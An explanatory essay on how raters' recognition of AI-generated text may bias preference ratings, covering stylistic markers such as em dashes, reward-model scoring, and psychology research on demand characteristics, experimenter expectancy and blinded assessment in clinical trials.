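# How recognising AI-generated text changes human ratings of it

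## What raters are asked to judge, and four reasons they might mark a text down

In human evaluation of AI-generated text, people rate the writing of language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers need these ratings because nobody has a formula for measuring how clear an explanation is or how tactful a letter is. But raters have been reading model-written text for years, and many believe they can recognise it. A rater who recognises it may judge the content as before, or may mark the text down for how it sounds. If such mark-downs are common, the ratings don't measure what their users think they do. That would distort both the models that developers train on them and published comparisons between models and human writers.

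### From a choice to a score

Raters usually see a prompt (a question or instruction a user might type) and two responses, and pick the better response. The evaluation is usually blind, meaning that raters aren't told who or what wrote either text. Their choice is a preference judgment, a term that also covers a score for a single text. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) treats choosing between two responses as the base method, but also describes projects that had people rank groups of responses, and one that collected scores from 1 to 5 before the ranking.

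The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard record of a comparison as the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Some datasets add written critiques, but the basic record does not include the rater's reason. The textbook also cautions that preferences are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematical problems are. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable people may disagree, and a rater may favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

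Developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which response people would prefer. Its scores then guide the training of the language model. Leaderboard operators use similar votes to rank models. Researchers also use preference judgments to compare models with people, for instance by asking readers to choose between a model's short story and a professional author's. Raters are hardest to keep blind in that last case, because one of the two texts is human and a rater who recognises the AI-generated one knows the source of both, even without labels.

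Reward models and many leaderboards turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, the model assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the choices people make are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If text A has the score $r_A$ and text B the score $r_B$, the chance that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

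Only the difference between the scores matters, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100 whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. If the scores are equal, each text should win half the time. In practice, developers know the raters' choices but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model until those choices become as probable as possible. The score therefore represents, in the words of another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using".

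### Stylistic signatures

One of those aspects could be a stylistic signature, meaning a feature of wording, punctuation, structure or formatting that is much more common in a model's text than in comparable human text. Wikipedia's volunteer editors point out, in a guide to AI writing that FlowingData quotes, that novelists use more em dashes than most people do, so a fair count has to compare model text with human text of the same kind. *The Economist* did this with its own journalism. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, it describes asking four companies' models to write versions of its articles from summaries, which gave it 55,940 sentences of human and AI prose to compare. It then compared the AI texts with other news outlets' journalism, in case it was only detecting its own house style.

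In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models the titles and abstracts of 200 language technology papers from 2019 and had the models write the papers afresh. The original authors had used "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-6-sol, the newest model in the test, used it 1.98 times, or eighteen times as often. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, did not overuse the phrase, with a rate of 0.08. Anthropic's Claude models used it much more than the 2019 authors but less than the newer GPT models. The rate in published papers of the same kind also rose, from 0.134 in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026, probably because many authors now write with a model's help.

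AI-generated text also differs from human writing in sentence structure. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found an average of 7.13 groups of three parallel items per model document, compared with 3.73 for human experts. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that five models used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and Markey, 2024) compared human and AI-generated text across several genres. *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, Johndrow's Carnegie Mellon University account of that study, reports that models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, ...") at two to five times the human rate, and that versions of ChatGPT used "tapestry" about 150 times as often as people do.

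The em dash is the sign of AI writing that most readers could name. According to McGill University, an independent researcher called Freeburg found it 3.28 times as often in essays by GPT-4.1, now an old model, as in human ones. Later counts of published text cannot separate human from machine writing, but they show that readers now see em dashes much more often. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined the Discussion sections of nearly 70,000 medical preprints. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 4.23% contained an em dash, compared with 20.3% in 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate on recently published web pages roughly doubled, from 5.79 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 11.19 at the start of 2026.

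Some signs of AI-generated text have already faded, so a rater who learned in 2024 to look for "delve" would catch little with it today. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* used the surplus of "delve" and similar words in medical abstracts to estimate that models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tracked such words in papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026, while "underscore" kept climbing over the same years, from 0.12 to 1.23. Of seventeen published marker words, eleven had more than doubled by 2024, but only six still showed a doubling by 2026. Kosch and colleagues suspect that newer models stopped producing the best-known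 marker words, which is plausible, though their counts cannot prove it. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found a similar split in four collections of preprints, where "delve" became less common while em dashes kept increasing.

None of these rates can show who wrote a particular page. Czuma says the em dash is a marker for populations of papers and cannot identify a single paper as AI-written. Recognition therefore means a rater's belief, right or wrong, that AI wrote a text, based on the text itself and not on a label. The reasons people give suggest that this belief is often wrong. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collected such reasons, and many contradict each other: the text was too friendly or too formal, or it contained errors or suspiciously lacked them. Some people could say only that it was "soulless" or sounded fake.

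### Four reasons for the same choice

Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the fridge. One answer reads: "No. Bread goes stale because its starch recrystallises, and that happens fastest at fridge temperature. Keep the loaf in a bread bin for two or three days and freeze what is left." Another reads: "No — bread goes stale because its starch recrystallises, a process that happens fastest at fridge temperature. Rather than refrigerating the loaf, keep it in a bread bin for two or three days — and freeze what is left." Both give the same verdict, reason and advice, but the second has two em dashes and a "rather than".

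If 70 out of 100 raters choose the plain answer, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that its score is about 0.85 higher than the other answer's, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. Raters could split this way for at least four reasons.

The raters may be applying a *source penalty*. If so, they lower the answer's rating because the dashes make them think AI wrote it, and they would not mind the dashes in a text they knew a person had written.

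*Feature dislike* means the rater marks a text down for a feature they dislike, whoever wrote it. A rater who finds em dashes irritating would mark down a newspaper column for them just as readily.

In *cue inference*, the rater cares about content but uses style to guess at it, treating the feature as evidence of a fault that is hard to check, such as carelessness or error. Few paid raters will look up the chemistry of starch. A rater who has seen fluent chatbots make mistakes may take the dashes as a sign that nobody checked the claim about fridge temperature, and may pick the plain answer as the safer choice.

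The last reason is the *demand response*, in which raters shift their ratings towards what they think the study or the employer wants, or to make themselves look discerning. An annotator who suspects that the company is testing whether they notice machine-written prose has a reason to reject the answer with the dashes, whatever they privately think of it.

All four reasons would lead a rater to choose the plain answer, and the recorded data would be the same for each: a prompt, a winner and a loser. More than one reason can also affect the same rater, who may not know which of them determined the choice. Researchers can distinguish the reasons only by changing something else. Convincing proof that a person wrote the answer with dashes should remove a source penalty but leave feature dislike unchanged, while a trusted fact-check should weaken cue inference.

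Real pairs of texts are seldom as clean as the bread example, because a signature can come with a change in content. *Not X, but When* found that people use the Mandarin "not X but Y" less often than models do, and that a larger share of the models' uses reject an alternative the context gave no reason to consider. A reader who objects to one of those is objecting to a flaw in the reasoning, which the rating should reflect. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in essays that people wrote with a model's help, and connects this to a loss of argument from personal experience. A rater who marks such an essay down for sounding like AI may in effect be marking it down for having nothing personal in it.

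### What the rating is supposed to measure

Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the ratings are for. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture and nothing else. A rater's distaste for em dashes contaminates a rating of accuracy, but it belongs in a rating of how much people enjoy reading an answer. Cue inference is harder to classify. Style may be the best evidence available to a rater who cannot check the facts, and relying on it improves the judgment as long as the style is associated with more errors. Once newer models keep the style and make fewer of the errors, the same habit makes the judgment worse, and the rater has no easy way of noticing. A source penalty belongs in only a few constructs (the sincerity of a condolence letter might be one), and it is hard to think of any that includes a demand response.

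Testing whether learning to recognise the signature changes the rating of unchanged content requires comparing raters who have learned to recognise model prose with similar raters who have not, with both groups judging the same pair of texts. Looking only at the experienced raters could mislead, because the inexperienced ones may not start out neutral. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined two public datasets in which people had chosen between responses. With length held constant, responses that contained "rather than" had 1.37 times the odds of being chosen in one dataset and 1.24 times the odds in the other. Those responses may have been better in other ways, so the figures do not prove that anyone liked the phrase. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a signature lowers a text's ratings before raters have learned to notice it.

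In the bread example, if inexperienced raters chose the dashed answer 55 times in 100, it would lead by about 0.20 in log-odds. If experienced raters chose it only 30 times in 100, it would trail by 0.85. The effect of learning would be the difference, about 1.05, which is larger than the deficit among experienced raters alone. But this figure would not identify the cause. A source penalty requires raters to recognise AI writing, and so, largely, do cue inference and demand response when a mark of AI writing triggers them. Feature dislike can also grow with learning, just as a colleague's verbal tic becomes hard to bear once somebody has pointed it out.

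## Participants who work out what a study is about: Orne and later tests

A demand response depends on what a rater thinks somebody else wants. Psychologists were testing how much such guesses change behaviour long before language models existed. Much of that work goes back to Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he argued that participants try to work out what an experiment is for and then help it succeed, often without realising it.

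### Tasks that nobody would stop doing

Orne wanted to test whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter has. He needed a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse or soon give up, but his team could not find one. In one attempt, they asked each participant to add every neighbouring pair of numbers on sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to a sheet. The experimenter handed over about 2,000 sheets, took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. The participant was still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up.

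The team then made the task worse by having participants pick up a card after each sheet for their next instruction, which was always to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. People still carried on for several hours with little sign of hostility. When asked afterwards, they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. Orne also describes a quicker demonstration in which the experimenter asked people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had agreed to do the experimenter a favour tended to ask "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment tended to ask "Where?"

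Orne acknowledges that these were informal trials with three or four people in each group. They also show obedience rather than bias, since somebody who adds numbers all afternoon has followed an instruction without distorting an answer. Orne links obedience to bias with an argument about motive. He thought student volunteers shared the researcher's hope that the study would contribute to science, so they wanted it to succeed. They often asked at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Such a "good subject" treats the experiment as a puzzle, looks for its true purpose and responds in a way that supports the hypothesis.

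Orne called the clues to a study's purpose *demand characteristics*, "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the room and the procedure itself. If students take the same test before and after a treatment, any of them can tell that the scores are supposed to change. The purpose of a procedure may be obvious to psychology undergraduates but not to soldiers, and a cue can affect only the participants who notice it. Similarly, a pair of answers with em dashes in only one of them could reveal a study's purpose to an annotator who has read about em dashes and AI, but not to one who hasn't.

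Orne wrote that participants who become fully aware of what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they bias their answers the other way. He therefore did not think that obvious cues have the strongest effect. A rater who realises that a study is about prejudice against AI, for example, might favour the AI-generated text.

### Checking what participants have guessed

In one of Orne's earlier hypnosis studies, the effect under investigation appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. He learned this by asking them, but he warns that this *post-experimental inquiry* easily goes wrong. Participants know that guessing too much may disqualify their data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose the data, so both enter what Orne calls a "pact of ignorance". To avoid this, he began with an open question about the experiment's purpose, refused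 to accept "I don't know", and had the interview conducted by someone who had not seen how the participant behaved.

Even an honest answer given after an experiment may describe a guess that the participant formed too late to affect their responses. A rater who has just rejected ten texts with em dashes could conclude from those rejections that the study was about em dashes. Orne therefore also used a *pre-experimental inquiry*, in which people from the same population saw the materials and heard the full procedure but did not do the task. They then said what they thought the hypothesis was and how they would have behaved. If their predictions match what real participants do, demand characteristics become a plausible explanation, though Orne called the method an approximation rather than a proof.

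Orne's third check used simulators, people who could not enter hypnosis and were asked to fake it. The experimenter met simulators and hypnotised people in random order without knowing which were which. The simulators deceived even well-trained hypnotists. They had only the cues of the situation to guide them, so wherever they behaved like the hypnotised group, those cues could have been enough to produce the behaviour, though this doesn't show that the hypnotised group was faking.

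The most convincing experiment in the article concerns sensory deprivation. Researchers had reported striking effects from shutting people away from light and sound. Orne and a colleague kept the alarming parts of the procedure, including release forms and a red panic button, but removed the deprivation. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Ten control participants spent four hours in the same room without a panic button, and were told they were controls. Of 14 measures, 13 differed between the groups in the predicted direction, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% level, and a combined test gave p = .001. Both groups were equally isolated in the same room, and differed only in what the arrangements led them to expect.

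### Good, faithful, apprehensive and negativistic participants

Later psychologists doubted that everybody wants to be a good subject and described other roles. A *faithful* participant follows the instructions and tries not to act on any suspicion about the hypothesis. An *apprehensive* one worries about making a poor impression and gives whatever answer looks competent. A *negativistic* one works out what the researcher wants and does the opposite. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, also mention participants who don't care what the researcher expects.

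Suppose an annotator notices the dashes in the answer about bread and decides that a chatbot wrote it. A good subject will reject the answer if they think the company wants to train its model out of that style, but choose it if they think the company wants its own model to win. A faithful annotator will follow the guidelines instead. If those cover only accuracy and helpfulness, the two answers tie, and the dashes affect the choice only through feature dislike or cue inference.

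Apprehensive annotators probably reject text with dashes, because praising a chatbot's prose could make them look undiscerning. But if their employer scores them on agreement with colleagues, they are safer choosing what they expect their colleagues to pick. Negativistic annotators reverse the good subject's choice, and indifferent ones ignore the company's wishes. Recognising AI-generated text could therefore raise or lower ratings, and opposite shifts could cancel out in an average while still making individual ratings worse.

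### How large the effects are

Orne had shown that demand could matter without establishing how much it usually does. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured it by creating it on purpose. They told some participants that they expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. Let $a$ be the response that people would give if they had no wish to please the researcher, $a^+$ the response after a push upwards and $a^-$ the response after a push downwards. As long as the open push is at least as informative as any hints already in the study,

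$$a^- \le a \le a^+$$

The gap between $a^+$ and $a^-$ is then the most that the hidden hints could have moved the response.

The researchers ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, most of them from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The eleven tasks were standard ones from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger or pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. In the mild version of the push, participants in an investment task read, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" (or less) than they normally would. The average gap between participants pushed towards more and those pushed towards less was 0.13 standard deviations. It was close to zero for unpaid key-pressing and reached 0.29 for people deciding how much to return to a partner who had trusted them with money. In a stronger version,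 participants read that they would "do us a favor" by giving more or less, and the average gap was 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06.

If raters' leanings between the two bread answers were normally distributed and the raters split evenly, a gap of 0.13 centred on that split would mean that a mild push could move the plain answer's share between about 47% and 53%. A gap of 0.6 would mean that a strong push could move it between about 38% and 62%. Neither would produce the 70-to-30 split in the bread example. This conversion is only a rough illustration, because none of the eleven tasks involved judging text.

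In one experiment people did the same task twice, and the second time they were asked, as a favour, to shift their response in a particular direction. About 65% did so, 30% did not move and 5% went the other way. Negativistic participants, who do the opposite of what is asked, were rare in these games.

Many experiments compare two conditions, and demand effects cancel out of the comparison only if they are equal in both. De Quidt and colleagues imagine somebody who would naturally give a stranger $4 of $10. If the stranger knows about the choice, the participant infers that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. If the stranger doesn't know, the participant infers that the researcher wants selfishness and gives nothing. The measured effect is $5, all of it due to demand. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the condition itself supplies the hint. The same can happen when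 raters compare AI-generated and human text, since the difference in style may also suggest the purpose of the comparison.

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes the difference between conditions. They repeated five well-known political science designs in surveys of more than 12,000 people and randomly varied how much respondents learned about the purpose. In one design, which was close to a preference judgment, people saw two news items side by side, with randomly assigned headlines and outlets, and chose the one they would rather read. Some also read that the researchers expected people to favour outlets friendly to their own party, while others read that the researchers expected the reverse. Neither statement detectably changed the effect of the outlet. Revealing the hypothesis did not help to confirm it in any of the other designs either.

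Mummolo and Peterson found that offering some respondents 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis sometimes made the measured effect larger. In an experiment on whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, the offer increased the effect of calling that country a democracy by 14 percentage points among MTurk workers. In an experiment on welfare, the increase was five points and only borderline significant. The same offer had no detectable effect on respondents recruited through Qualtrics, a survey company.

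Two more recent studies also found little effect of experimenter demand. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) gave 2,254 participants a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes to a group, and told some of them the hypothesis. This changed what participants believed the study was testing, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) acted as a dishonest researcher might, pushing the two conditions of an experiment in opposite directions. They tried this on four classic results with laboratory participants, MTurk workers and members of Prolific, another online panel, and could not eliminate or reverse any of them.

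The broadest estimate comes from *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combined 252 effects from 52 studies that openly manipulated demand. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The average is a poor guide to any single study, because results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.46 and 0.89. Negative values mean that people moved away from the hypothesis, and if the effects follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, roughly a quarter of them are negative. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the same problem in economics and conclude that its potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. That is a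 fair reading of economic experiments, but the meta-analysis gives less reason to extend it to a task that nobody has tested for demand effects.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth mainly report how far a push moves a response, while Mummolo and Peterson report how far it changes the difference between two conditions. A push that moved both conditions equally would leave that difference unchanged, so it would appear only in the first measure.

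Attention also matters. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) takes up the objection that demand effects look small online because so few people read carefully. Without any hint, a third of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could pick the right hypothesis from a list. In their first survey, stating the hypothesis raised that share by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, so it informed at most about a fifth of the people who were shown it. If each of those people had shifted their answers by ten points, the group average would have moved by only two, which is easy to miss. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because Woodley and colleagues' participants took in the hypothesis and still behaved as before.

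The model behind the bounding method helps to separate the remaining possibilities. A participant chooses the response $a$ that maximises

$$U(a) = v(a) + a\,\varphi\,E[h]$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of the response to the participant, apart from the researcher's wishes. $E[h]$ is the participant's belief about whether the researcher wants a low or a high response, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\varphi$ is how much the participant cares about those wishes. If $E[h]$ or $\varphi$ is zero, there is no demand effect. Inattentive respondents never form the belief. Woodley and colleagues' participants formed it, but perhaps did not care enough to act on it. *The good-subject effect* (2008) found that participants who knew the hypothesis tended to confirm it, but that this depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. This fits a $\varphi$ that differs from person to person.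 The paper also found signs that the usual end-of-study questions about suspicion fail to detect what participants knew, as expected from Orne's pact of ignorance.

The effect of a small wish to please also depends on the shape of $v$. Such a wish will barely change the response of a participant who has a strong reason to prefer one, but it can decide the choice when several responses are about equally good. Committed partisans choosing their news have strong reasons for their choice, while raters comparing two equally accurate answers about bread may have almost none.

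Personal contact is a less convincing explanation. Orne's participants dealt with an experimenter face to face, and Mummolo and Peterson argue that online surveys remove many of the cues such meetings provide. But Winichakul and colleagues also found only limited responses among laboratory participants. There is little evidence from outside laboratories and online panels. For *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (2012), McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton searched for dedicated studies and found few.

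### Effects of being studied

People may also change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it, whether or not they have guessed why. The standard example of this reactivity is the Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting for women who assembled switches and wound wire coils. In the familiar story, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights.

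Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the original records, which most scholars thought lost, in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The records do not support the story that output rose whenever the lighting changed. Engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, so workers first saw the new lighting on Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays without a lighting change, because Saturday output was always very low. Output also fell when the experiments paused for the summer, but it fell in rooms that had already left the experiment too, so the season is the more likely cause.

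There may still have been a weaker effect. In one of Levitt and List's analyses, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began. Output also responded more to the lighting changes that the engineers made than to natural changes in daylight. Levitt and List treat these results as hints, and a stronger conclusion would be hard to justify with only three rooms and a rising trend in output.

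Medical researchers have looked for the effect in newer studies. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* examined 19 studies designed to test whether taking part in research changes behaviour. Most found some evidence that it does, but they differed so much that the review could draw few conclusions about the effect's size, conditions or mechanism. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe their trial of whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Uptake rose both with and without the materials, while public health data indicated a decrease. Being in the trial, or something else the practices had in common, may have changed what they did. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *Research participation effects*, propose replacing the Hawthorne label with the broader term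 in their title, which seems sensible because the name now has little to do with the factory.

According to *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, which covers 104 studies, asking people about a behaviour affects whether they later perform it. Researchers have to expect something similar if they ask raters whether AI wrote a text and then ask them to score it, because the first question could make raters think about AI when they hadn't been.

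Many members of online panels have taken part in hundreds of studies. Mummolo and Peterson cite work by Chandler and others that found smaller treatment effects among experienced participants than among newcomers, although experience might be expected to help people spot a hypothesis and so produce larger effects. Mummolo and Peterson take this as a sign that experienced participants are indifferent or even negativistic. The effects could equally be smaller because a manipulation works less well on people who have seen it before.

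### Paid annotators

None of these studies recruited people who compare AI responses for a living. MTurk workers come closest, because they need a good approval record to keep getting work. The bounding experiments required an approval rating above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks. But each study took only a little of the workers' time, and they had no reason to learn what one employer likes.

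Of these findings, Mummolo and Peterson's result on bonuses applies most directly to annotators. Their MTurk workers mostly ignored the hypothesis until it affected their pay. An annotator whose pay or continued employment depends on matching the answers in a quality check always has that kind of incentive, so the null results for people with nothing at stake offer little reassurance. The point about equally good responses probably applies too, because developers often need annotators to choose between two competent answers, and even a slight wish to please could decide the choice.

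The small average gap from a mild push is a less reliable guide. Months of guidelines and corrections can teach an annotator far more about the employer's wishes than one line in a survey does. The bounding method works only if the researcher's statement is more informative than what the participant already believes. Suppose annotators' experience puts their belief that the company wants the dashes rejected at 0.6, on the model's scale from −1 to 1. A statement to the contrary with a strength of 0.3 would lower that belief only to

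$$\frac{0.6 - 0.3}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37$$

They would still lean towards rejection, and the supposed bounds would miss their natural response.

Orne's participants worked carefully at additions that had no purpose, so diligence should not be taken as a sign of good data. His explanation, that they wanted to advance science, applies less well to annotators, who work for wages and may not share that wish. The Hawthorne evidence is limited and concerns how much people produce, not what they prefer. Annotators are also always monitored at work, so observation matters mainly when a separate study adds more of it.

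Annotators who have seen every kind of test item may react less to an experimenter's manipulation, as Chandler's experienced participants did, but their months of reading may also make them quicker to notice a stylistic signature. Studies that ask the same people for repeated judgments need fewer raters, and a 2021 paper by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston reported that repetition did not distort the results of survey experiments. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion rests on six experiments with fairly professional respondents. This limitation is serious for research on the general public, but smaller for research on annotators, who are also professionals.

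De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth point out that pressure from an employer can be part of what a researcher wants to measure, rather than a source of error, because people feel it in ordinary work. If the guidelines call for prose that doesn't sound machine-written, rejecting the dashes is part of the job. But if the guidelines require only accuracy, and annotators have concluded from past corrections that the company dislikes dashes, their ratings will contain a preference nobody asked them to express.

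## Assessors who know or guess the condition: Rosenthal and clinical trials

Orne studied people who guess what a researcher wants. Raters can do that too, but their judgments are also the measurements. An assessor's own expectations can distort a measurement even if nobody else cares about the result. Psychologists have looked for this distortion in students who train rats and teachers who assess pupils, and medical researchers have looked for it in doctors who know which patients received a treatment.

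### Rats, photographs and schoolchildren

In the early 1960s the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode had 12 students each teach five rats to run a maze. All the rats were of the same strain, but six students were told that theirs came from a line of good maze runners and six that theirs came from a line of poor ones. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reports that the supposedly bright rats did better from the start, while some of the supposedly dull ones would not leave the starting position. Students with "bright" rats found them more pleasant and said they handled them more often and more gently. Gentle handling could make a rat run better, so the students' expectations may have affected how the rats ran and not just how the students judged them. But the students described their handling only after they knew how their rats had done.

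Rosenthal and Fode also had students show people photographs of neutral faces. The viewers rated whether each person had just experienced failure or success, from −10 for extreme failure to +10 for extreme success. Students who expected an average of +5 got an average of 4.05, while those who expected −5 got −0.95. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, objects that each student collected ratings under only one condition, so the study could not show whether an expectation changes the difference between two conditions. Chow therefore had 20 students show 24 smiling and 24 sad faces to 146 people, after telling the students that earlier researchers had obtained an average of +5, 0 or −5. Smiling faces scored higher than sad ones by 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 points in the three groups, and these gaps did not differ significantly. The students' expectations did not significantly affect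 the overall averages either.

The objection is sound, but Chow's test is weak evidence about raters. His students expected a certain average across all the faces and had no reason to expect a wider gap between smiling and sad ones. A rater who thinks AI writes badly does expect a gap between the two answers on the screen. Chow also anticipates the reply that a smiling face is less ambiguous than a neutral one, so expectations have less room to affect its rating. Two competent answers to the same question are more like the neutral faces, which leaves more room for a rater's expectations to affect the result.

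Rosenthal's best-known study took place in a California elementary school. Teachers heard, in a casual remark at the end of a staff meeting, that a test had identified about a fifth of the pupils as likely to make unusual intellectual gains. The names were chosen using a table of random numbers. The named children gained more on an intelligence test than the others did, and in the first year the gains were largest in the first and second grades. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a review of the dispute that followed, traces the whole effect to bizarre outliers and to IQ scores outside the possible range. It concludes that the effect on IQ is zero if the critics are right and very small if the advocates are right, and that the correlation is never consistently much above 0.2. Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect* cites a 1984 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by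 Raudenbush, which found a real but small effect.

The teachers also described their pupils, which is closer to what raters do. They described the named children as happier, more curious and more interesting than the rest. Among the other children, the more a child's IQ rose, the less favourably the teacher described that child. If raters react to unexpected quality in the same way, a good answer could earn less credit when they think AI wrote it. However, the finding about the other children depends on the same disputed IQ scores.

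*Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005) concludes that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they influence those results. Raters who expect mistakes in AI-generated text may also be accurate.

### How an expectation reaches the data

An assessor's expectation can affect the data by changing how the assessor behaves towards the subject, or by biasing scoring or recording. *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) separated real changes in behaviour from measurement errors by repeating a famous experiment in which people walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. Doyen and colleagues first tested 120 people, using hidden infrared sensors and experimenters who did not know who had seen which words. Participants showed no sign of slowing, averaging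 6.27 seconds after the old-age words and 6.39 seconds after neutral ones.

They then recruited ten new experimenters and let them know which participants had seen the old-age words. Half the experimenters learned to expect these participants to walk more slowly, and half to expect them to walk faster. The sensors still ran, but the researchers described them as unreliable and asked the experimenters to use a stopwatch as well. The 50 participants produced these average times, in seconds:

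| Experimenters expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 | +0.43 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 | +0.52 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 | +0.06 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 | −0.63 |

The sensors also showed participants slowing down when the experimenter expected it, so something in the experimenters' manner probably influenced the participants. Experimenters who expected fast walking recorded a difference of 0.63 seconds that the sensors did not detect, so it came from the timing. With only ten experimenters, the exact sizes are uncertain, but the disagreement between stopwatch and sensors is hard to explain without biased measurement.

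A rater's expectations cannot change a finished text, but they can change the answers a rater gets when chatting with a model before scoring it, since someone who expects poor answers may put less effort into the questions. Researchers can also influence raters when they explain the task, and a hint in that explanation would be one of Orne's demand characteristics.

Raters who only click on the better answer have little room to record their judgments in a biased way. Annotators who count errors or mark clumsy sentences have more room, because they can overlook a fault or count a doubtful one, much as an experimenter can press a stopwatch early. The risk grows if they know the hypothesis, as the annotators did in one 2026 study of AI-sounding wording.

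Biased scoring is the main danger for raters who only read the text, and no instrument can check how clear an explanation is. When comparing two answers, a rater who expects AI to be careless may search for mistakes in the one whose dashes suggest AI wrote it and skim the other. The rater may also find the same fault in both and forgive it only in the one that seems human.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients

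Clinical trials are the closest parallel, because assessors there often judge results that they can no longer influence. A trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, and blinding hides the assignment from patients, staff, assessors or all of them. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists the ways that knowing the assignment can bias a trial. Patients may follow the protocol less closely or look for treatment elsewhere, and staff may give one group more attention. Assessors may also judge the outcome differently, which is the only one of these biases that applies to rating a text.

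Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, isolated the effect of assessors knowing which treatment patients had received. They found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio of failure with and without the experimental treatment, once from the blinded assessments and once from the unblinded ones. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors made the experimental treatments look better.

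A few changed verdicts can produce a bias of this size. In a hypothetical trial with 100 treated patients and 100 controls, blinded assessors count 40 unhealed wounds among the treated patients and 50 among the controls. The odds ratio is (40/60)/(50/50), or 0.67. If unblinded assessors change only ten of the 200 verdicts, judging ten of those 40 wounds healed, the odds ratio falls to (30/70)/(50/50), or 0.43, which is 0.64 times as large. In the real trials, reversing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between blinded and unblinded results.

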